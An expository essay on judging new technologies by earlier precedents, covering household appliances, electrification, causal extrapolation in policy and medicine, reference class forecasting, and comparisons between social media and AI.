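| Housewives' hours a week | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothes, including sewing and mending | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
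| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, managing, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Cooking, cleaning and clothes took a farm housewife about 44 hours a week in the 1920s and the average housewife about 33 in 1965. That is a drop of a quarter, but housework didn't shrink at all if it also includes shopping and child care. Mothers spent more time on their families in 1965, as the advertisement for electricity had suggested they would, but they did not get that time from sweeping, since cleaning took as long as ever. They seem to have saved it on food and clothes, which they more often bought ready-made.

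Researchers still disagree about what the diaries show. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared the surviving original diaries from 1924 to 1932 with recent ones and rejected the older conclusion that housework time had not declined. Their comparison spans 85 years of rural women's lives, including the large fall after 1965, so part of the disagreement is about when housework time fell.

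The hardest comparison to make is with what would have happened without the technology. In the 1920s diaries, women with electricity and plumbing worked about as long as women without them. In a 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi, black and white homemakers both worked about 53 hours a week, though most of the black families had no water supply in the house. Taken alone, these findings suggest that appliances saved no time, but women who had the machines may also have kept higher standards, which would hide a saving.

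Britain provides a rough check, because most homes there went without the new technology for much longer. Horrell and Humphries (2026) found in *'Elbow grease and yellow soap'* that British women's hours of housework rose substantially between the late eighteenth and the mid-twentieth centuries as standards went up. If American standards were rising in the same way, steady hours in America may mean that machines did the extra work. This is suggestive at best, since Britain and America differed in many other ways. Still, most American families would probably have worn dirtier clothes without washing machines, a difference that can't be seen in hours of housework alone.

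Ramey also shows that theory alone doesn't predict whether cheaper appliances reduce housework relative to paid work. In her model, the answer depends on how easily machines substitute for a person's labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, people shift toward paid work; if it is below 1, they shift toward housework; and at exactly 1, nothing changes. Her own rough estimate was 0.8, close to 1.

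The right comparison depends on what the precedent is being used to decide. Someone deciding how far to believe the sellers of a new labor-saving device should compare what earlier sellers promised with the hours people actually spent on housework afterward. Whether families were right to buy washing machines depends instead on how they would have fared without them, and by that comparison they surely were.

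### Judging too early

Electric light bulbs were on sale by about 1880, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But the economic historian Paul David found that around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, figures repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* from Faster, Please!. In *Computer and Dynamo*, written in 1989 for economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, David supposed that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were everywhere except in the economic statistics.

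The gains came later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured how much American manufacturers produced for a given amount of labor and capital. This grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, it rose by at most 35% over the thirty slow years and by more than 60% over the ten fast ones.

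Part of the delay was slow adoption, because replacing a steam plant that still worked wasn't profitable. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided around 80% of factories' drive capacity around 1900, and that electric motors reached 78% only in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

The other part was how factories used the motors. At first many owners attached a large motor to the old shafts and belts to drive a group of machines. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-story buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. In the 1920s a good investment climate let firms build such plants.

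David and Wright do not give electricity all the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages in the 1920s were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Both changed whom firms hired and how long workers stayed. A critic of electric power in 1900 and a promoter who said that motors alone would transform the factory would both have been wrong.

"Give it more time" can be used to excuse any disappointing technology. It was a good excuse for electric motors in 1900, because factories had hardly begun to use them, so figures for the whole economy couldn't show their effect. The same excuse would not have worked for vacuum cleaners in 1965. Seventy percent of American homes had one by 1960, and cleaning still took nine and a half hours a week. How long to wait before judging a technology should therefore depend on when it came into wide use, much more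 than on when it was invented.

It can be too early to judge a technology even when it is widely used. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, when the decade of fast productivity growth was only beginning. Defenders of a technology who ask for patience at that stage should have to say what users have yet to change, and show that those who have already changed it are doing better. Defenders of electricity could have done this during the 1920s, when the industries that electrified more also got more out of their capital. Praise can also come too early. *The New Republic* first welcomed radio as a way to "dispense with political middlemen," but by 1930 it had concluded that American radio was "going to waste."

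### The promises people remember

Mosco's paper collects grand predictions about new technologies. The president of General Electric expected radio to bring "general and perpetual peace on earth." Promoters of the telephone said it could "save the Nation," and in 1939 David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America called television "a torch of hope in a troubled world." Anyone who judges technologies by predictions like these will conclude that they all failed. But Mosco says openly that he was looking for myths, and nobody makes a similar collection of dull predictions, such as early promoters' correct claim that people would shop by telephone.

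Suppose promoters make twenty separate predictions about a technology, each with a 90% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If people made twenty independent promises about a technology, and each had a 90% chance of coming true, critics could still point to at least one broken promise almost nine times out of ten. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence that the technology fell short. The number of promises made and the share that came true would be much better evidence.

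People also forget the promises a technology kept, because they get used to the results. An arc lamp in a shop window drew a crowd in 1880, but people soon stopped looking, and the electric signs that first appeared in the 1890s became ordinary too. People born a few years after the telephone arrived told an interviewer, "Seems like we always had a telephone." Sober forecasts are forgotten in a similar way. Smith's "electronic highway" now serves as an example of cable hype, but Smith also warned that "short term commercial considerations will dictate the form of the network," which is more or less what happened.

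But promoters often make extravagant promises because they work, and people who gained something by a promise can hardly complain when others hold them to it. Surman says that the cable companies entered the cities "with promises of technological plenty for all." If a city let a company in because its managers said that cable would revive local democracy, then reviving local democracy is a fair test, even though the idea sounds silly now. The same goes for what General Electric's president said about radio, since the company owned the Radio Corporation of America and had a great deal to gain.

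The reply doesn't cover every grand remark. The guests who toasted the telegraph in 1868 were celebrating something that already existed, and it is hard to see whose decision they could have changed. A sales pitch also doesn't show by itself that buyers believed it, since cities might have let cable in for the extra channels alone. A critic who cites an extravagant promise as evidence should be able to say who made it, who acted on it, and what those people would probably have done without it.

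### Stating the claim

"Labor-saving appliances didn't save labor" is a memorable but poor version of step 1, because whether it is true depends on how the listener interprets it. A usable version is longer: "Early in the twentieth century, sellers told American mothers that electrical appliances would save them time on housework. By 1965, when most homes had such appliances, full-time housewives still worked about 52 hours a week, about four hours less than in 1920, and smaller families and more schooling can account for the difference." A critic can check each part of this version: who made the promise and to whom, the measure, the dates, and the comparison. It is also consistent with the work having become much lighter, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim that appliances did harm.

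Sanders and Schneier's remark that social media "was supposed to amplify our voices" would need the same treatment. It leaves out who expected this, and a founder courting investors, a journalist and a teenager opening an account may have expected different things.

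## Why it fell short, and whether the cause is present in the proposal

The World Bank once funded a project in Bangladesh that gave extra food to poor mothers and young children and taught families about nutrition. Its model was a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where malnutrition had fallen fast. In Bangladesh very little changed. After six years malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in the areas without it, according to Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*

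Caregivers in the project areas knew more, on the whole, than caregivers elsewhere, so a failure to learn the lessons doesn't seem to explain the result. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, pass on a better explanation, which is that the mothers who learned the lessons often had little say. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a wife who lives with her husband's mother usually defers to her on household matters. Families also tended to use the project's food to replace everyone's ordinary meals rather than as an extra for the mother and child.

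Suppose a charity now wants to serve cooked lunches in Bangladeshi schools, and an opponent cites this failure. If the food did no good because relatives ate it, or because mothers had no say, the lunches avoid that problem, since children eat them at school. If the rations were too small, a lunch of the same size will fail too. All three explanations fit the disappointing figures, but only the last is a reason to expect the lunches to fail.

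### Where to look for the cause

Causes of failure come in several kinds, and the kind determines where a critic should look for the cause in the proposal.

Some failures come from the technology itself. Doctors used to give heart patients drugs to reduce irregular heartbeats, believing this would also reduce deaths. Howick and colleagues describe a trial of 1,827 patients in which 4.5% of those taking two of these drugs died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. The drugs also acted on the body in a way that nobody had suspected. A new drug that acts in the same way would be suspect in any country, whoever sold it.

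Ownership and funding can cause the same problems in technically unrelated technologies. The cable companies that formed a new oligopoly would have had the same reasons to do so if their wires had carried something else.

A program can fail because the place where it is tried lacks institutions it depends on. Mexico's Progresa program paid mothers who went for prenatal care and kept their children in school, and some thirty countries now have similar programs. Cartwright reports that Progresa's founder, Santiago Levy, warned that such programs will obviously fail in many of the places that want them, in some cases because they would send people to clinics that do not exist. A failure caused by missing clinics would not be evidence against paying mothers in a country that has clinics.

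How people respond depends on their circumstances. In some places, people used free malaria bed nets as fishing nets, an example Khosrowi (2019) discusses in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. When a government acts on a pattern it has observed, firms and families may change their habits in response, and the pattern disappears. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls such policies "structure-altering," as Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book.

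A technology that has been adopted slowly up to a given date may still spread later. The slow start of electric motors in factories was a good reason to expect computers to take time as well, but it was no reason to think their effect would stay small.

### The extrapolator's circle

Checking whether the cause of a past failure is present in the proposal leads to a puzzle that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To know that the precedent is relevant, a critic has to know that the proposal works in the same way. But anyone who knew exactly how the proposal works would already know whether it will fail, and wouldn't need the precedent.

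LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, took up this puzzle in medicine. They asked what would entitle researchers to conclude from animal tests that a substance will harm people. They argued that the animals and people must share the causes behind the effect, and must not differ in any way that matters to it. They doubted that the second condition usually holds. Pigs break down 95% of phenol by a reaction that handles only 12% of it in people. Even in rats and mice, which are close relatives, results matched for only 70% of the chemicals tested for causing cancer. LaFollette and Shanks argued that the only sure way to find out whether a difference matters is to test people, which animal tests were meant to avoid.

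They still thought animals were a useful source of hypotheses about people. On that view, a failed technology could show only that a problem is worth checking for in the next one.

One way to avoid the circle is to rely on a track record instead of causes, but the record has to include false alarms. A defender of rat tests had pointed out that every chemical known to cause cancer in people also causes it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks answered with a study in which rats also got cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in people. Similarly, a critic who compares every new technology with social media will be right about all the harmful ones but wrong about the rest.

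In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Steel proposed a better solution, in which researchers learn the whole chain of causes in the animal, then compare it with the human chain only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. The best stages to compare are usually late ones, because an early difference matters only if it affects later stages.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Aflatoxin affects rats much more than mice, so researchers needed to know which animal people resemble. All three species convert the poison into the same intermediate substance. Mice then neutralize it very efficiently, while rats and people don't. In rats, the intermediate bound to DNA and caused a particular mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the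 laboratory. The rat was therefore the better guide, and researchers reached that conclusion without feeding aflatoxin to anyone.

Howick and colleagues think that this is still circular. Somebody had to study human tissue to show that people process the poison as rats do, and they say that this study makes the rats redundant. That goes too far, because the human studies covered a few steps in the chain and the rat studies showed where those steps lead. Neither would have been convincing alone. Their better objection is that Steel's shortcut works only if researchers have found a stage through which every effect must pass. The heart drugs killed patients by a route that nobody had included in their account of how the drugs worked.

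Khosrowi raises a difficulty that matters more for new proposals, because they usually haven't been tried yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had cancer, so the researchers were explaining past events. But in a region where nobody has handed out bed nets, there are no figures on how many families hang them properly, so there is nothing to compare with the region where the nets worked.

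Researchers can still check some of the steps between handing out nets and preventing infections. They can catch local mosquitoes and see whether the insecticide kills them. They can ask families what they would do with a free net or, since people tend to overrate their own good intentions, what their neighbors would do. The answers can show whether families would use the nets for fishing, but not how many infections the nets will prevent, so the original trial is still needed.

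Steel's method is close to Bartha's test, which requires a link in the known case and no known break in that link in the new one. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, likewise found Steel's method "not different in spirit" from older accounts of analogy. Steel adds advice about where to look for the break.

### Supporting conditions

The same cause can have different results in the two cases, because causes seldom act alone. *When randomization is not enough* uses the example of a seed, which grows into a tree only in fertile soil, to explain why trials of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, have disagreed. Cartwright calls the other things a cause needs its "support team."

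In her simplest model, the outcome Y for a person is

Y = a + bX + W,

where X is the policy, W stands for other causes that add to the result, and a is the starting point. The number b looks like a constant, but it stands for all the supporting conditions together. It may be large for someone who has them and zero for someone who lacks even one. A trial measures the average of b among the people in the trial. The same policy can therefore have a large effect in one country and none in another, even if the equation is the same in both.

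Cartwright complains that experts infer "it will work for us" from "it works somewhere." Critics who say "we tried that and it failed" make the same unsupported inference from a past failure to a future one.

Smaller school classes helped pupils in Tennessee, so everything the policy needed must have been in place there. A similar policy disappointed in California, where at least one condition must have been missing. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, point to the supply of good teachers and classrooms, but test scores alone can't show which condition was missing or whether there was more than one. A promoter who supplies the one condition that everybody blames for an earlier failure therefore still can't promise success, because another may be missing too.

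It also helps to ask how a policy works. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, use the example of a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. The tax could cut sales because shoppers mind the higher price, or because it reminds them of the government's health warnings. The price deters shoppers only if they notice it and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. The reminder works only if they have heard the warnings and care about their health. If the tax worked mainly as a reminder, a country that copied it without the warnings should expect a much smaller effect. Manufacturers also weakened the tax by finding cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they didn't have to raise prices as much. The paper calls such an influence a detractor and advises planners to look for one at every step.

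### Adjusting for a known condition

If we know which condition matters and how common it is, adjusting the forecast takes only arithmetic. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one setting can be used in another. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)`

Here y is the outcome, such as success, and z is the condition it depends on. The term do(x) means that somebody introduces the technology x, which is different from observing places that happen to have it. P refers to the past settings and P* to the new ones. The formula takes the past success rate under each condition and averages those rates, weighted by how common each condition is in the new settings.

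Suppose a technology succeeded in 70% of towns where officials oversaw it strictly and in 20% of towns where oversight was weak. Only 20% of the past towns had strong oversight, but 60% of the new ones will. The expected success rates are

past: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

new: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

The 30% figure that critics cite is accurate for the past, but it reflects the old mix of towns, and the new mix is better.

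The formula doesn't require anyone to know how the new towns will turn out, only how many of them will have strong oversight, which councils can find out beforehand. It does assume that the rates of 70% and 20% will still hold. Khosrowi distinguishes three ways in which places can differ: in how common a condition is, in how strongly it acts, and in whether it acts in the same way at all. The formula corrects only for the first. If strong oversight brings success in only 40% of the new towns, the forecast becomes

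0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32,

and nearly all the improvement is gone. Worse, a condition can change direction. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school system but hurt them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. There the formula would raise the forecast when it should lower it.

A single precedent can't supply the numbers either. One failed town with weak oversight reveals nothing about how towns with strong oversight do.

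### Social media and AI

Sanders and Schneier blame weak oversight too, but the amount of harm is less certain than their two essays suggest. In 2025 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues published results from two large experiments run before the 2020 US election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better than people who gave it up for one, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The gain from giving up Instagram was 0.04 of a standard deviation. The same research project found no clear effect on political polarization. These experiments can't show what a country without social media would be like, because the people who logged off still lived among people who hadn't.

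The earlier essay, *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, has better evidence for the middle of the causal chain than for its end. It cites research showing that posts hostile to political opponents get the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter, and that people are more likely to share false information than true. It also cites a 2022 survey in which Americans blamed social media for coarser politics, but the survey only shows what Americans believe about the cause.

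Some of the essay's five attributes of social media cause others. Because advertisers pay, companies want to hold users' attention and know a lot about them, which leads to surveillance and gives companies a reason to spread whatever gets a reaction. Lock-in and network effects, the pull of a service that everyone else already uses, lead to monopoly. So the most important questions about AI are who pays and what stops people from leaving.

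Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two technologies on 21 features and found 12 in common. The count itself means little, but several of the features bear on the five attributes:

| Attribute | Damage on social media, in Sanders and Schneier's account | In AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | rewards whatever holds attention | varies by product; some users pay, but most Americans who use AI daily use free versions |
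| Surveillance | companies gather personal data to sell targeted ads | present; users may tell an assistant more than they would post |
| Virality | spreads outrage and falsehood | absent from a private chat, though AI can write material for social media |
| Lock-in | friends and saved posts make leaving hard | partly present; the assistant knows the user, but friends don't have to move too |
| Monopolization | a few firms dominate and treat users worse | large firms lead, but without the pull of friends on the same service |

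Advertising is the hardest of these causes to judge. Appel noted in late 2024 that the prominent AI companies leaned toward subscriptions, whereas social media depended on advertising. Sanders and Schneier expect AI companies to face pressure to put ads in conversations, where users may not be able to tell good advice from a paid mention. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, warn that researchers often describe a cause too concretely for it to apply elsewhere. "Advertising" may be too concrete here, and a more general description is that the company earns more by holding people's attention than by serving them well. A company that sells subscriptions could also have that motive if people who chat for hours are the most likely to renew, though the motive would be weaker if long chats were expensive to run.

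Lock-in has different causes in social media and AI chatbots. People find it hard to leave Facebook because their friends are there, and a copy of their old posts wouldn't change that. A chatbot doesn't connect its users with each other, so any of them can leave without the others. They would lose what the assistant has learned about them, and some would lose something they regard as a friend. A rule that let people take their data to a rival service would therefore solve much more of the problem for AI than for social media.

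The law may differ too. US law has largely shielded social media companies from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's words come from the company's own product, and Air Canada was held liable for a promise its chatbot made to a customer. Courts have not settled how far that liability extends.

The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect AI companies to collect intimate data and make it awkward for users to leave, but not to expect private chats to polarize voters, because nobody in a private chat passes on a stranger's angriest remarks. When AI does add to polarization, it does so through social media. Researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT.

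Even so, AI may do harm in ways that social media did not. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, notes that several suicides and suicide attempts, mostly by children, have been linked to AI companions. Wu thinks some social media rules on harmful content and addictive design would help, within limits. But AI companions could also accumulate social power, and Wu sees no existing social media rule that would deal with that.

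### Is it too early for rules?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the lesson that lawmakers draw from social media. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that nobody knows whether early rules would have made the online world better. People disagree about what "better" means, and Congress has still not passed a federal privacy law that many of its members want. Rules can also backfire, as when a measure against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. Lawmakers twenty years ago knew even less than lawmakers do today. On this view, regulating AI too early would give up benefits in health and education and help China catch up.

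This is a strong reply to the senators who wish Congress had acted sooner on social media, but a weak one to Sanders and Schneier's case for data portability. An assistant that knows its user well is hard to replace, and we can see that without predicting the world of 2045. ITIF accepts that specific harms may justify rules but wants the government to identify them first. Tracing a cause of harm from social media to AI products is one way to do that.

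Sanders and Schneier's explanation could also be tested, which would be more useful than arguing about what Congress might have done in 2005. They note that Europe adopted a broad privacy law nearly ten years ago, and that American companies work hard to protect personal data, but only for their European customers. If weak privacy law was a main cause of what went wrong with social media, Europeans should have suffered noticeably less than Americans. If they haven't, then either the law was too narrow or the trouble had another cause.

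### An argument that names its cause

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on many precedents to argue that a technology's effect on wages depends on who directs it. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes their target as the "productivity bandwagon," the belief that machines which raise output will also raise everyone's wages. When owners choose alone, they tend to use technology to replace and monitor workers. Workers share the gains when they are strong enough to demand it, or when new machines create new tasks for them.

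In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled, according to estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that 300 years of history prove that technology drives wages up. Most people are far better off than their ancestors, but someone who started work in 1800 would have seen little of that gain by 1840.

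Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later gains partly to workers and citizens who organized and forced owners to share. Allen attributes the lag in wages to growth itself. On his account, the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose and paid for the investment that growth required, and the lag should ease once there is enough capital. If AI follows Acemoglu and Johnson's account, wages will lag for as long as owners alone decide what to automate. If it follows Allen's, wages should start to catch up without any change in who decides, though a forty-year wait would last most of a working life.

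The explanation that wages depend on who steers a technology can fit any outcome if we infer who had power from whether wages rose. It needs evidence of power that doesn't depend on wages. Acemoglu and Johnson offer some from the United States, where a company that buys equipment or software to do a job pays about a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired people to do it. Anyone can check whether that is still true when companies decide how to use AI.

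Computers are a harder case for them because they blame the direction that technology took from the 1970s onward but also list globalization and weaker American unions among the causes, and these are difficult to separate. Chesterman accepts most of their history but finds some of their remedies vague. They propose limiting the tax advantages of automation, taxing digital advertising and denying patents to surveillance technology. They don't discuss public ownership, which is odd in a book that blames private owners for steering technology the wrong way.

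## Which earlier cases to compare

Sanders and Schneier compare AI with social media, and Acemoglu and Johnson compare it with textile mills. Other writers compare it with nuclear weapons, electricity or the printing press. A speaker can describe any one of these cases correctly, including its cause, and still mislead an audience, because another precedent would have led to a different forecast.

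This can happen without any intent to mislead. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven, an oil port in Wales. Officials thought Milford Haven was the most similar site and didn't study others. In 1986 two researchers objected that the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Neither that wreck nor the years before it could prove whether the refinery was a good idea. The officials needed to know how often tankers have bad accidents across all such ports.

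### From one case to a class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from, and the base rate is the share of them that ended a certain way. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the idea. Kahneman was on a team designing a new course for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had given up, that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and schools rarely used the course.

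The expert had known all this when writing down the first guess. Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought that ignoring such information was perhaps the main source of error in forecasting. A forecast built from the details of the project is called the inside view, and one built from the record of similar projects is called the outside view. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes a three-step procedure for taking the outside view, known as reference class forecasting:

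1. Find a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Work out from reliable data how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

In statistical terms, the forecaster moves the planners' best guess toward the average for the class and widens the range around it.

Transport projects show how much difference this can make. On average, railways cost 44.7% more than planners forecast, after allowing for inflation, and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. A railway with the average overrun and the average shortfall would cost 1.447 / 0.486 ≈ 3 times as much per passenger as planned. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement rather than poor data. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large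 transport projects in 2004, after a study by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi for the department.

For railways, there is a large class of earlier projects to compare, and their outcomes can be measured as numbers. Arguments about new technologies rarely have either advantage. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that suitable classes are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a class as both art and science, even for infrastructure.

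### Which class?

The online assemblies that the invented town is considering belong to several classes at once. Suppose somebody has counted how many local forums in the region were still meeting after five years:

| Class | Forums | Still meeting | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local forums | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Forums that met online | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Forums with members picked by lot | 8 | 6 | 75% |
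| Online, with members picked by lot | 1 | 1 | 100% |

An opponent can say that the assemblies have a 30% chance of lasting and a supporter can say 75%, and both can have the figures right because they are comparing different earlier cases. *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) describes the same difficulty in business. Managers can sort past projects by scope, budget or technology, nobody knows for certain which is right, and the probability changes with the choice. Using only the forum most like the proposal doesn't help, because one case is too few to estimate a probability.

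Of the 52 forums whose members were not picked by lot, 12 lasted, or 23%, compared with 75% of the eight whose members were. The gap suggests that the lottery, or something that usually comes with it, makes a difference, so the 30% for all forums is probably too low for the assemblies. But if the towns that hold lotteries also pay the members, and this town won't, then 75% is too high. With only eight cases, the gap could also be luck.

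Some people call a dispute over which earlier cases to compare "reference class tennis." *The Outside View isn't magic* argues that a good explanation of the earlier failures settles it, and gives the example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Schools rewarded for better test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching children more, and factories rewarded for the number of shoes they make have the same problem. However many such failures there are, they aren't good evidence that a central bank will fail if it uses interest rates to target a level of national output, because what caused them is absent here. No shoe manufacturer would falsify its sales to influence a national total to which it contributes almost nothing.

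People debating a new technology often have neither a good explanation nor a good class of earlier cases. *Multitudinous outside views* criticizes people for using a poor class because they can't find a better one. The town council would then do better to say "somewhere between 30% and 75%" than to pick one row of the table.

### What "outside view" came to mean

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked AI forecasters to stop using the phrase. Someone had said that people must rely on the outside view to understand AI takeoff, a leap far beyond human ability, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if many such leaps had already happened.

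From memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed what people meant by "the outside view". Some meant reference classes. Others meant extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting for a bias by feel, or distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on a second list of what people called "the inside view". Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and worried that the good reputation of reference classes was spreading to the other methods.

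That reputation comes partly from the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran from 2011 to 2015. In each of four years, volunteers given an hour or less of training, including advice to look for comparison classes, were between 6% and 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. The training taught several techniques together, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone. The questions were also mostly about political and economic events that would be settled within about a year, which is very different from predicting a technology's effects on society over thirty years.

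In a review of Kokotajlo's essay, one reader argued that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that asking what somebody means by "outside view" would be enough. The reader also thought the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. Another reader saw a real difference between the two lists, because one is about patterns and the other is about how things work. Kokotajlo called the milder advice to ask what people mean "very sensible" but stood by his original advice.

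Prompted by a reader, Kokotajlo added the correction that a reference class needs many cases and a close fit, and that what people offer as one is often only an analogy. A useful test is whether the proposal differs from the cases in the class more than they differ from one another. A new city railway fits in a class of earlier city railways. AI probably doesn't fit in a class of radio, television and social media, because those all carry messages from people to other people, while an AI system can also write the message or do the job. So "three out of three disappointed" is not a base rate for AI, though the comparison may still be a good analogy.

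### Asking experts to list the cases

Green and Armstrong devised a way to use analogies that keeps the forecaster from settling on a convenient one. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how they resemble the situation and how they differ, scores each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and says which possible outcome it matches. The administrator then makes the forecast by a fixed rule, such as adopting the outcome of the case the expert scored as most similar.

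They tested this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, each with three to six possible outcomes. They found experts through email lists on subjects such as conflict management and forecasting, and threw out eight responses from people who had recognized a conflict. Sixty-six experts working unaided made 106 forecasts, and the analogies produced another 97. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with what guessing would achieve:

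| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| An appliance maker offers a supermarket chain a new sales arrangement | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Sports players threaten to strike for 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Nurses threaten more strikes after colleagues get big raises | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| An employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
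| A telecommunications company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| A country threatens to bomb its neighbor's new dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| A manufacturer decides how many plants to build with costly new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in every conflict except the nurses' dispute, though in the takeover both did worse than chance.

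Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the cases with other people made forecasts more accurate. Forecasts were right 56% of the time when the expert could think of two or more analogies, and 38% when the expert could think of only one. The figure was 60% when experts with two or more analogies also had direct experience of the closest one. That is the most impressive number in the paper but also one of the least reliable, because it rests on 23 forecasts. If those were independent, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way.

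It isn't clear why having more analogies helped. The rule used only the closest case, and when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Perhaps the extra cases gave experts a better choice of closest match, or perhaps people who can think of several cases know more about the subject. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because experts weren't assigned different numbers of analogies to find. The paper gives a better reason for using a fixed rule. In 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

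The 46% figure for conflicts can't be carried over to forecasts about AI or online democracy. A conflict has a few parties, a short list of possible endings and a date by which everybody knows what happened, and an expert may have seen dozens like it. Nobody has lived through a dozen changes on the scale of electric power, and people still disagree about how some of them turned out, as the long argument over housework shows. Even on more ordinary questions, there is limited evidence that using similar past cases improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong mention a study in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take. Those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their estimate. In another study, a structured way of using past sales promotions to forecast new ones did no better than an expert buyer.

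The procedure is still an easy check on an argument that cites a failed technology. Critics would find it harder to rely on social media alone if they had to list every similar case and score how similar each one is before anyone looked at the outcomes.

### Old fears

People often answer warnings about a technology by reversing the argument from failed hopes. They argue that because earlier fears of novels, radio and television were wrong, today's fears are wrong too. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, writes that overblown panic has come with any new technology, and recalls 1940s newspapers warning that the first electronic computers, a "controlled monster," could become "the monster in control." Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, draws the lesson that technology makes lives better.

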